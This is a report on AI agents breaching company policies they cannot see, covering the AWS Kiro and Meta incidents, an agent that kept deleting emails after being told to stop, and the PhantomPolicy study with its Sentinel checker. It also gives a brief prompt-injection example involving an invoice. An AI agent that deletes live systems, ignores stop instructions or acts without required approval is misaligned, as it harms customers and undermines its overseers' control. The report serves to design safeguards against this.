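# When deployed AI agents break company policies that nobody consulted

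## What company policies cover and how an AI agent is deployed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools that send an email, read a file, change a customer record or issue a payment. Companies use agents to answer customers, prepare insurance paperwork, sort IT tickets and write code. They also have policies on security, on who may see which data, and on what the law requires them to keep, delete or report. Companies wrote most of these rules with people in mind. An agent can break one of them while doing exactly what its user asked, and a team can build and launch an agent without anyone checking which rules apply.

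### The parts of an agent

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe agents as systems that can make decisions and act, with limited human supervision, to achieve complex goals. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give a more mechanical description, which makes it easier to see where a company rule could enter. They treat an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools. At each step the model reads the conversation history, including the results of earlier tool calls, and produces either another tool call or a text reply. The model has no information about the company beyond that history and what it learned in training.

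The history normally begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the agent's role and limits. The person or team that configures and launches the agent, whether inside the company or at a vendor, writes this prompt. This report calls them the builder.

Each tool call goes to another system, such as an email server or a finance database, which accepts or refuses it based on the account the agent is using. Sometimes the agent has its own account. Often an employee gives it their login, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, describes as already common. The agent can then do whatever the employee can do, and because the logs may show only the employee's name, it is hard to tell afterwards who did what. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends a unique identity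 for every agent. Its rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. This is sensible, but it still allows users to pass on rights they have but don't need.

### Three kinds of policy

An organisational policy is a rule an organisation sets for how its work is done. Many policies are written in a handbook, but others are unwritten customs. For example, a finance team may know that nobody changes the ledger during an audit.

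Security policies protect systems and the credentials used to access them. The most familiar rule bans sharing passwords, and an employee who gives an agent their own login may have broken it before the agent does anything.

Data-access policies determine who may see or receive which information. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the software company SAP, gives the example of an agent that writes financial reports and must not read confidential forecasts without authorization.

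Compliance policies turn outside obligations, mostly legal ones, into working rules. A common example is a retention schedule, which sets how long staff keep invoices or customer records before deleting them. Mohammadi and colleagues also list approval workflows, usage quotas and the requirements of privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the American HIPAA, which covers health data. They warn that an agent rated correct on benchmarks may still fail in production because it violates such rules.

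The three kinds overlap. Emailing a customer list to a supplier could breach all of them at once. Responsibility for them is also split among different policy owners: the security, legal, privacy, records and human resources functions. A builder who has spoken to the security team may not have heard from the others.

### Policy, permission and instruction

A policy defines what is allowed. A permission is what a system technically lets an account do. An instruction is what somebody tells the agent to do, either in the system prompt or in the request. People cause a lot of confusion when they mix up these terms, as in "the agent was allowed to do it".

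Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve any purchase above €5,000. A department head asks an AI purchasing agent to order laptops for €7,200 from a supplier the company has used for years. The system prompt tells the agent to complete purchase requests promptly. The agent acts under the department head's account, and the purchasing system accepts orders of any size from that account because the company has always relied on department heads to get the second approval first. The agent places the order, which breaches the policy even though the agent had both the instruction and the permission to place it.

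The threshold comes from a worked example in Koch's (2026) position paper *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, which separates the objective a company sets itself from the technical controls meant to achieve it. Koch argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework on paper while having no meaningful control over its deployed agent at the moment the agent acts. He proposes that every control name an owner who is accountable for its connection to the objective.

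Permissions that allow more than company policy does are an old problem. NIST attributes it to legacy technology, poor implementation and the gradual accumulation of access rights, and expects agents to make it worse because they work faster than people and may reach a goal in ways nobody foresaw. A company could hope that training, or hesitation before a large order, would keep a human employee within policy, but an agent has no such background unless somebody supplies it.

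IMDA makes a related distinction between an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, and its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. This distinction is useful for design, but a builder can set both carefully without ever reading the company's policies.

### From idea to launch, and after

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few first-hand accounts of how teams build agents. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, and based their main results on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, and many probably came from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are a better guide to common practice at that time than to exact rates.

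A deployment begins with an idea for work that an agent could take over, usually to save time. Among practitioners with deployed agents, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason and 12% gave risk mitigation. This is the easiest stage at which to consider company policies, because someone can ask which rules a person doing the same job has to follow. IMDA's guidance for this stage is about risk, including factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions can be undone. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos scored every type of IT ticket for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review before an agent took over its helpdesk. Dayos did not let the agent handle production deployments or security changes, but let it handle access requests without an engineer, with audits every two weeks. That may be reasonable, but a low risk score does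 not show whether a company's access policy lets software grant the request.

Next the builder connects the agent to tools and data. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. A data owner who receives an access request can apply company policy by asking what the agent is for and attaching conditions. If the agent runs on an employee's existing account, nobody needs to grant access, so this review doesn't happen. Booth and colleagues leave open how even a careful data owner can limit an agent to the rights it needs when its builder cannot fully predict what it will have to do.

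Humans wrote 79% of the system prompts in the survey, either alone or with a language model's help, and 52% of deployed agents had prompts of under 500 tokens, which is less than 400 words of English. That is enough room for a few rules but not for a company's policies on security, data and compliance. An agent with a short prompt may still follow those policies, since a builder can also write rules into the workflow or let the agent look policies up. But the prompt is the easiest place to put a rule, and builders largely fill it with what they happen to know. According to the interviews, the longest prompts belonged to agents that deal with outside clients and need extensive guardrails.

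Testing can also reveal whether an agent follows company policy. IMDA advises companies to test whether an agent follows set procedures and asks for human approval when it should. Such a test needs a case in which the rule applies. An agent tested only on orders for €200 keyboards can pass every purchasing test without reaching the approval threshold. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly say that compliance tests may have to be private and written around the company's actual policies. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions in live use. These methods pick up complaints, so they can miss a policy violation when the user got the laptops and has no reason to complain.

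Many companies start with small deployments under close human supervision. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened. A human reviewer can stop a policy breach if they know the rule and are still reading the requests. NIST warns that when agents ask for approval too often, people learn to click "allow" by reflex.

After launch, builders add tools, swap the underlying model and connect new data, while policy owners revise their rules on their own schedule. An agent that could only read one folder raises new questions once it can also send email. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources after such a change, and whether the user may see the result. IMDA wants companies to define in advance which changes trigger a new review.

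Company policy could be considered at each of these stages, but only if someone who knows the policy is involved. IMDA's illustrative division of duties covers senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but has no separate entry for legal, privacy or records staff. A PwC case study in the same document does include a risk team that considers regulatory requirements. When practitioners were asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, 17% compliance and 3% governance. One way to involve policy owners is a pre-launch review in which they can require changes or stop the launch.

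### Four points at which a rule is lost

The laptop order can go wrong in four different ways, and they call for different repairs.

1. Nobody identifies the rule. The builder works in IT, has never placed a large order and has not heard of the €5,000 threshold. The purchasing department, which owns the rule, does not know that the agent exists.

2. Someone identifies the rule but does not give it to the agent. Purchasing mentions the threshold at a project meeting, everyone agrees that it matters, and the prompt and the tools stay as they were.

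3. The agent has the rule but lacks the facts needed to apply it. Say the prompt includes the threshold and forbids splitting an order to stay below it. The department head asks for €3,000 worth of laptops. A colleague ordered the other €4,200 worth for the same project yesterday, and the agent has no access to that record. When the missing facts lead an agent to carry out a forbidden request, the result is what Wu and Gong call a policy-invisible violation.

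4. The agent has both the rule and the facts, places the order anyway, and nothing in the purchasing system stops it. Two things have to fail here, the model's compliance and the company's enforcement.

A more obedient model helps mainly at the fourth point. At the first two, it has no rule to obey, although a cautious model might guess that a company would want a second signature on a large order and ask. At the third, it could ask about other orders if it had reason to suspect them.

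### Misalignment without a hostile agent

Alignment usually means that an AI system does what the people it works for want. An agent ordering laptops for a department head also works for the company, which wants the laptops too but requires a second signature on the order. If the agent places the order without that signature, its behaviour is misaligned with the organisation, whether or not it has an aim of its own. IMDA's category of "unauthorised actions" is also based on behaviour, and includes acting without an approval that company policy requires, whatever the reason.

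Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For instance, the attacker might add an instruction to an invoice to change the supplier's bank details. Defences against prompt injection look for hostile content or limit what it can achieve. The department head's request contains no hostile content, so a filter that searches for an attack will find nothing. Wu and Gong therefore assume that the user is acting in good faith and may not know the rule or may have momentarily forgotten it. They also distinguish their cases from ordinary authorisation failures, because the user may be fully authorised to use the tool.

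Deliberate misuse is harder to identify because the purchasing log does not show what the user knew. A department head who knows about the threshold and uses the agent to get round it leaves much the same record as one who has never heard of it. A hard limit in the purchasing system would stop both orders, whereas guidance to users would help only when the user did not know about the threshold.

An agent can also disregard a rule that is in its history, which happens only at the fourth point of loss. Wu and Gong exclude this case from their definition, which covers only cases where the deciding information is absent. Before anyone calls an agent disobedient, they need to check whether its history contained both the rule and the relevant facts when it acted.

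## How agents bypass access and approval rules written for people

Many access and approval rules are not enforced by software. For example, a handbook might require two engineers to agree before anyone deletes a live database, while the access system lets any one of them delete it alone. This rarely mattered when people did the work, because engineers asked each other first.

When a company requires a second engineer to approve deletions, an agent whose account has the right to delete can skip that approval without breaking into anything or disregarding any instruction it has received.

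### How an agent inherits an employee's access

Suppose an engineer has worked for an online shop for six years, first on payments, then on search, and now on reporting. Her account still has the permissions she needed in each job, including permission to delete live databases. Her team also shares a role, which in cloud systems is a set of permissions that anyone on a list can take on for a task. The role also allows deletion, because somebody once had to clear out old servers.

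She has never used most of this access. She knows which systems customers depend on, she would mention a deletion in the team chat before making it, and typing the commands would give her time to reconsider. The company relies on these habits, though none appear in her account settings.

The engineer starts a coding agent to repair a fault in the reporting tool. The agent runs under her login or the shared role, with all the permissions that come with it. It reads the error messages and tries two repairs, but both fail. Rebuilding the tool from scratch would probably fix the fault, but that means deleting it first. The engineer would have rejected that idea because customers are using the tool. The agent sends the delete command, and the system accepts it because the credentials are valid. The deletion finishes before a colleague could have answered a message.

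Every technical check in this example worked as the company had set it up. The rule about two engineers failed because the company relied only on a conversation to enforce it, and that conversation didn't happen.

Some safeguards also fail because agents work quickly. An alert that reaches the team after five minutes may be early enough to stop a person making a risky change by hand, but it is too late if an agent makes the change in ten seconds.

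### Least privilege and the two-person rule

Security teams have long limited excess access through least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task needs. The engineer's agent would then have an account that can only read the reporting tool's logs and restart the tool. If the agent tried to delete something, the deletion would fail, whatever the agent's reason and whether or not it knew the rule.

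Companies apply the principle of least privilege loosely to their employees, because narrow rights mean more access requests and more waiting, and a manager who trusts an engineer sees little harm in a few spare permissions. But the manager granted those permissions based on that engineer's judgement. When an agent inherits the account, it gets the same permissions even though nobody has assessed it.

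Least privilege also protects little when a task requires a dangerous permission. An agent whose job is to remove unused databases must be able to delete databases. For such tasks, companies use the two-person rule, under which one person proposes an action and another approves it before it takes effect. Banks use it for large payments, and software teams use a version called peer review for code changes. The second person may spot a mistake, and no employee can do serious damage alone.

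A company can enforce a two-person approval rule in its systems, by holding a command until a second account approves it, or it can trust people to follow the rule. Agents can undermine the rule even when systems enforce it. If an agent proposes a change and the engineer who started the agent approves it, the log may show two parties although only one person has judged the change. An agent with access to two employees' accounts could in principle supply both approvals. To ensure that a second person judges the change, the rule has to require approval from a human other than the one the agent is working for. Few companies would have specified this when only people proposed changes.

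### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

The most discussed case of a missing second approval comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service that lets customers track their spending, was interrupted in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times first reported the interruption on 19 February 2026, and Amazon disputed the story the next day, according to TechTarget.

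The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times account based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. Gizmodo adds that two people usually have to approve Kiro's proposed changes, and that the engineer in this case had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees.

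Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a misconfigured role led to the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action.

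The two explanations agree on more than the public argument suggests. In both, an agent used an account that had more permissions than it should have. They differ over what to blame and in their implications for the approval rule.

If the Financial Times is right, Amazon normally required a second person's approval, but its systems did not apply that rule to an agent using this engineer's access. The mechanism is similar to the one in the online-shop example. It is unclear whether anyone had decided that engineers with broad access could work without a second approval. If someone had, the agent broke no rule, and the fault was in the exemption.

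If Amazon is right, the role's settings allowed more access than the company intended. The approval rule then matters less, because a correctly configured role might have stopped the deletion without involving a second person. Amazon fairly points out that a person could have caused the same interruption, but that doesn't show how likely a person would have been to delete a live environment in order to fix it. Amazon also said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is weaker than having evidence that they are equally common.

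Kiro's default setting does not resolve the criticism about approval either. The tool requests authorisation from the engineer using it, so the setting adds at most that engineer's consent, and a two-person rule also requires approval from someone else.

Afterwards Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder also mentions staff training, and argues that the timing of these measures casts doubt on Amazon's claim of simple user error. This argument is weak because companies often add safeguards against user error. The choice of safeguard is more informative, because if peer review became mandatory only after December, some route to production access did not require it before. The new rule restores review by a second person whichever tool the engineer uses, and it would help under either explanation.

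The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second event seems to have occurred, but little is publicly known about its cause.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

A few weeks later, in early March, the website and app of Amazon's shop, a separate business from AWS, went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out or see prices. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

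Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, discussed them at a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that the note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, somebody removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or someone may have checked the draft and found it wrong.

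The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. In its published correction, Amazon again said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Because Amazon disputes the report, it is not established that the company adopted the sign-off rule.

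Such a two-person rule would be awkward to enforce because it depends on how an engineer made a change. Someone has to know that AI helped, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention it. A rule based on which system the change affects avoids this problem. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a measure of this kind at Amazon, a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires two reviews and written documentation before any deployment to 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. If the report is accurate, it is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the reviews would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI.

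Amazon said in its correction that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Roytburg quotes the statement with "an agent" where the published page has "an AI tool", but in both versions the software gave advice and a person acted on it.

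The incident is an unusual example for a discussion of policies that nobody consulted, because the tool did draw on the company's own documentation, which was out of date. Amazon has not said what the wiki page was about, so it may not have concerned policy, but an outdated policy page would cause the same problem. An employee may know that a page is three years old and that the team now works differently, but an agent that retrieves the page may have no way of telling unless someone has marked it as out of date.

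### Meta's Sev 1 incident

In the Amazon retail case, the AI tool led to the damage through an engineer's actions, not directly. The same was true at Meta in March 2026, where an agent's bad answer led to an exposure of internal data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) recounts that the employee who had asked then followed the advice. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. The Information first reported the incident, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. Meta confirmed it and said that "no user data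 was mishandled".

The agent that headlines called "rogue" took no technical action beyond posting an answer that only the engineer who requested it was supposed to see, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer and the employee's own reply. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* includes Clayton's statement that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

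That is true, and it is also convenient for Meta. The engineer who ran the agent had no chance to read the answer before it was posted. A person might have tested the advice first or posted it unread. The employee who followed it evidently had enough permission to expose the data, and the reports do not explain why one person could make such a change without anyone else's approval. An employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident worse.

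Applying least privilege to the agent would have helped only if it had removed the agent's right to post. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access as long as a human trusted its output. He sells products in this field, but his description fits the reported facts. Requiring a second approval for the employee's change to the access settings would have addressed the exposure more directly, and would have worked just as well if the bad advice had come from a colleague.

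### What the cases establish

No public account of these incidents shows that anyone failed to consult a policy. The Financial Times' sources described a missing second approval, but not whether the people who set up Kiro had asked which approvals applied. Amazon's phrase "misconfigured role" suggests that someone had decided what the role should allow, in which case the company knew the limit but the settings didn't match it. In Meta's case, "without approval" could refer to a written rule, a setting in the tool or simply what the engineer expected.

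Both sides of the Amazon dispute also have interests. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so a story about an outage caused by Kiro is especially unwelcome. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some engineers had told it that job cuts left them with more urgent incidents to handle, though Amazon disputes that link. Amazon's postmortem and Meta's incident report might settle the causes, but both are internal.

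The strongest evidence is what the companies concede. Amazon acknowledges that an engineer had more access than it expected, and that in a separate incident its systems let one mistake spread too far. Meta acknowledges that an employee acted on a bot's answer without adequate checks. These concessions suggest that permissions and informal checks can fail when agents are involved, even at highly skilled technology companies, but they don't show how often this happens. All the incidents became news because something broke or leaked. When an agent skips a second approval and makes a good change, the company has no outage to investigate and may never find out that the rule has stopped working.

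### Separate identities for agents

Giving every agent its own identity, as IMDA recommends, makes the logs clearer. It also lets the company set the agent's permissions without changing the employee's, and lets the security team shut the agent off while the employee keeps working.

For each request, the system should allow only what both the agent and its user have the right to do. If an agent's account can only read logs and restart servers, the agent can't delete databases, even when it works for an engineer who can. When it works for an intern who can only read logs, it can only read logs, so the intern can't use the agent to get more access.

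A separate account limits an agent's access only if its permissions are narrow. A builder who is tired of failed requests can give the agent broad rights on the first day. The agent then has too much access, as before, though the company has a better log of its actions. Someone also has to own each account and close it when the agent is no longer used. Even with its own account, an agent that has permission to delete can still do so without asking the second engineer.

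### Authorisation at the moment of action

The second engineer's approval has to come at the moment when the agent is about to act. For a deletion, the process could work as follows:

1. The agent submits the command, and a checkpoint outside the model holds it.
2. The checkpoint looks up the facts that the rule depends on, such as whether the database is live and who started the agent.
3. If the rule requires a second person, the checkpoint sends the request to someone other than the agent's user and shows exactly what the command would delete.
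4. The approval covers that one command on that one database and soon expires, so that the agent can't reuse it for something else.
5. The system runs the command and records both people's names.

The checkpoint has to be outside the model because an instruction to ask first is only text in the agent's history. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, asked the agent software OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. Privacy Guides, citing Yue's account, reports that it began deleting them anyway and continued after she told it to stop. If the email system had required her confirmation for each deletion, the agent's failure to ask would have done no harm.

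Builders can write the rule for such a checkpoint as policy-as-code, which software can apply automatically. Human approval is harder to get right. Accounts from two Amazon engineers support NIST's warning that people learn to click "allow" by reflex. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), an article on a local news site, reports that the company's top security engineer considers human approval of AI actions a broken model because "humans are not terribly consistent". In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says people come to rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing the code altogether.

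The volume of work explains part of this. If a careful review takes five minutes, a person who makes ten changes a day creates fifty minutes of reviewing, while an agent that makes 200 creates almost 17 hours. The company can hire more reviewers, accept careless reviews, or slow the agent down and lose some of the productivity it deployed the agent for.

Users can also switch the checks off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users choose when it must ask for permission, and Nolan reports that some programmers let it act more freely to save time. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using it to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop gave the automation wrong information about which systems were real. The agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that by letting the agent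 make and execute the changes from start to finish, he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. Grigorev was in charge of his own safeguards, but in a company, the person who saves time by switching off an approval often isn't responsible for the rule, so users should not be able to change the setting.

It makes sense to require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo or affect many people. Treadwell reportedly promised something similar, "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of Amazon's shop. But whoever sorts the actions must know what each one can affect, and an agent can reach a serious result through steps that each look routine. The checkpoint also enforces only the rules someone has put into it. If the finance team's rule against changing the ledger during an audit is only a custom, the checkpoint will let the change through.

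## How agents break data-sharing rules they cannot see

A checkpoint can pause a deletion because one or two facts, such as whether the database is live, determine whether the deletion needs approval. Rules on sharing information usually depend on more facts, including what a file is for, who the recipient is and where the contents came from. A company may keep those facts in personnel records, in document settings or only in somebody's memory, while the agent has just a file name and an email address.

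In April 2026, Wu and Gong of the software company Atlassian published a study measuring how often agents break data-sharing rules when they lack the fact that determines whether sharing is allowed. They then built a checker that has that fact.

### The onboarding folder

In the opening example, an engineer called David Liu starts work on Monday. A colleague asks an AI assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with Liu. The assistant lists the folder, finds three files called New Employee Handbook, Engineering Environment Setup and Team Reference Sheet, and shares them all.

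The Team Reference Sheet is a headcount-planning document with guidance on job levels and pay. HR had put it in the folder temporarily, and only HR and managers are allowed to read it. The agent couldn't tell this from the file listing, because the title is generic, the folder's path doesn't mention HR, and the tool returned no information about who may read each file. The colleague who made the request probably didn't know about the restriction either.

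A careful person might have opened the file first, noticed the pay guidance and asked HR about it. An agent could do the same if its builder had told it to read files before sharing them. That would help with this file, but reading gives no warning when a company has restricted a document whose text looks harmless.

### What makes a violation policy-invisible

Wu and Gong define a policy-invisible violation by four conditions, all of which have to hold:

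1. The user asked for the action.
2. The action is technically correct and makes sense given everything in the agent's history.
3. The tool responses in that history contain none of the company's policy information, such as a file's permitted readers or a contact's current status.
4. The action breaks one of the organisation's rules.

The condition about tool responses separates these cases from disobedience. If the listing had marked the Team Reference Sheet "HR only" and the assistant had shared it anyway, it would have ignored information it had. The definition allows the system prompt to contain general rules, such as "do not share HR documents outside HR". An agent can have that rule and still not know that the Team Reference Sheet is an HR document.

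The missing fact can also be something the agent did earlier. In another example from the paper, a user asks an agent to read an overview that the company wrote for a partner firm, and then the company's confidential internal financial report for the third quarter. The user then asks it to send a summary of both to Tom, a contact at the partner. The agent is allowed to read both documents and to send Tom the overview. It breaks the policy only when it sends him a summary that includes figures from the report, because he works outside the company.

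In this case the agent has the full text of both documents, but no record of the company's decision to keep the report internal. It might infer that decision, since people often treat quarterly figures as sensitive. But companies also publish quarterly figures, and the text alone may not show whether these are public yet. A check on attachments would find nothing, because the email has none.

Wu and Gong describe eight categories of violation. They fall into three groups according to the kind of fact that the agent lacks.

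| Hidden fact | Category | What the agent does | Risky cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status of the document or email thread | Oversharing | Shares a whole folder that contains a restricted file | 8 |
| | Audience restriction | Sends a file to someone outside the group that may read it | 8 |
| | High-value resource protection | Deletes or forwards a routine-looking email thread that belongs to a live legal matter | 8 |
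| The recipient's position | Temporal validity | Writes to a contact who has left or whose contract has ended | 7 |
| | Cross-context dataflow | Sends a confidential document to the outside party it is about, such as legal strategy to the opposing vendor | 6 |
| Where the information came from | Context boundary | Passes content from an internal channel to an outsider | 8 |
| | Text-output leakage | Puts confidential details that the user typed into the chat in an outgoing message | 8 |
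| | Accumulated session leakage | Uses a confidential document it read earlier in a message to someone who may not see it | 7 |

Different parts of a company hold these facts. The department that wrote a document knows who may read it, while HR or procurement knows that a contractor has left. Often nobody has a record of where the figures in a summary came from unless software keeps one while the agent works.

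### The PhantomPolicy test

The PhantomPolicy test measures how agents behave in such cases. It is set in an invented company with 30 contacts, 40 documents, three projects and four groups. Some names are deliberately confusing. Three contacts are called John Chen: a lawyer at an outside firm, another outside lawyer who no longer works for the company, and a manager in the company's legal team. No file has "confidential" in its name, and contact records don't show whether the person is still active.

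Sixty of the test's cases are risky: the obvious way to carry out the request breaks a rule. The other 60 are safe cases, which are permitted requests that closely resemble forbidden ones. A safe counterpart to the onboarding request might ask the agent to send the same three files to somebody in HR. Without safe cases, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. Three people reviewed each case, and at least two had to agree that it was plausible and correctly labeled.

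The study tested five models from early 2026 on all 120 cases, for a total of 600 runs. Each model's system prompt contained instructions to be fast and proactive, and the line "don't ask unnecessary questions, just get things done". People then read the record of every run, because an agent does not always do what the case writer expected. They changed 32 labels. In 14 risky runs the agent had avoided the violation, and in 18 safe runs it had broken a rule although the request was harmless.

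Agents broke policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs, or 95%. Each model broke policy in 54 to 59 of its 60 risky runs, and Wu and Gong advise against ranking the models on such small differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had the fewest violations in risky runs but the most in safe ones, eight out of 60.

The 95% figure covers risky cases designed so that carrying out the request would break a rule, so it doesn't estimate how often office agents break rules overall. It is also roughly what one would expect from an agent that has no sign of a problem and a prompt that discourages questions. Still, the result shows that a company can't count on a capable model to sense that something is wrong. The paper attributes the few avoided violations to wording in the user's message that happened to make the model cautious. A company can't audit that sort of caution, and it may disappear with the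 next version of the model.

### General rules in the prompt

All 600 runs were repeated with general company rules in the system prompt, but the agent was still not told which files were restricted or which contacts had left. Violations in risky cases fell from 95% (286 of 300) to 41% (122 of 300).

| Model | Violations in 60 risky cases, no rules in prompt | Violations in 60 risky cases, general rules in prompt |
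|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |

Rules help even when the agent lacks the facts needed to apply them, probably because it learns from them what to be suspicious of. Once its prompt forbids sending internal material outside the company, an agent has a reason to stop before sending a financial report to an outside address, though it must still guess that the report is internal because nothing marks it that way.

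Agents can also guess wrong in the other direction and refuse a proper request, but the published figures do not show how often they did. The figures for the safe cases cover only violations, with 17 in 300 runs when the rules were in the prompt and 18 when they were not. An agent that refused a proper request would not have broken a rule, so its run would count as safe. The fall from 286 to 122 may therefore have come with wrongly refused requests that nobody measured.

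Even so, a few general rules are easy to add, and they removed about two thirds of the violations for four of the five models. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano, one of the two cheapest models in the test. A builder who switches to it to save money could lose most of the benefit, even with the same prompt. Price alone is a poor guide, however, because GPT-5 mini cost about as little to run and did nearly as well as GPT-5.4.

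Another easy measure is to ask the user to confirm each message before it goes out. Wu and Gong did not test this, but they point out that the user often lacks the same fact as the agent. David Liu's colleague would presumably have clicked "yes". Whoever in HR had put the file there could have answered the question.

### Why a content filter misses most violations

Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects or blocks the movement or processing of sensitive data. In its simplest form, it searches outgoing text for patterns such as credit card numbers. A filter of this kind, built for the study, searched the records of the 600 original runs for amounts of money, small percentages and words such as "salary", "pricing" and "incident".

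The filter had a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of its alarms were correct, and a recall of 40%, meaning that it caught 40% of the violations. It raised alarms in 127 runs, five of them false, and missed 182 of the 304 runs with violations (286 in risky cases and 18 in safe ones).

The word list misses these violations, and adding more words would not help, because what makes each message a violation isn't in its text. An ordinary email to a lawyer who stopped working for the company last month contains no suspicious words, and neither does a request to delete an old thread that the legal department needs.

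The filter's precision would probably be lower in a real office, where most messages are harmless. In this test, about half of the runs were violations. A sales team sends prices to customers all day, and a filter that reacts to every amount of money would interrupt them constantly. According to the paper, the filter was not meant to represent commercial DLP products, which also use trained classifiers and information about the documents themselves.

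### How Sentinel checks an action

The paper then introduces Sentinel, a checker that has the facts the agents lacked. Its records form a graph, in which each person, document, project and group is a point and the relationships between them are lines. Each point carries details relevant to policy, such as whether a contact is active or who may see a document. People and documents also have a scope, which runs from external to team to internal to restricted.

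Sentinel checks an action by simulating it on a copy of the graph and testing fixed rules on the result. With the combined summary for Tom, it works as follows:

1. The agent reads the partner overview and then the financial report. Sentinel allows both, since reading is harmless here, and adds each document to a list of what the agent has read in this session.
2. The agent tries to email Tom. Sentinel holds the email and makes a temporary copy of the graph.
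3. On the copy, it draws a line from each document on the list to Tom, to represent information flowing to him.
4. It tests its rules on the new lines. The overview passes because its record marks it as suitable for partners. The report fails because its scope is internal and Tom's is external, and the rule says that a document's scope may not be higher than the recipient's.
5. Sentinel blocks the email, gives the report as the reason and discards the copy.

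The same rule about information flow covers the onboarding folder. The Team Reference Sheet's audience is "HR only" and David Liu is an engineer, so Sentinel blocks the sharing. Sentinel has seven rules. Four lead to a block and three to a request for clarification, for instance when the agent is about to delete an important thread.

Simulating the action lets Sentinel catch problems that arise only when several harmless steps are combined. But it treats everything the agent has read in a session as if it were in the next message. If a user asks about the financial report in the morning and wants to invite Tom to lunch in the same session, the rules as described would block the invitation too. Wu and Gong acknowledge that long sessions would need a more detailed record of which sources were used in each message.

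Information the user typed into the chat is harder to trace because it never passed through a file, so Sentinel compares amounts of money and percentages in the outgoing email with those in confidential documents. It misses a match if the agent writes "about four million" instead of the exact figure. The paper suggests that a production system compare meanings rather than exact text.

### What Sentinel caught and missed

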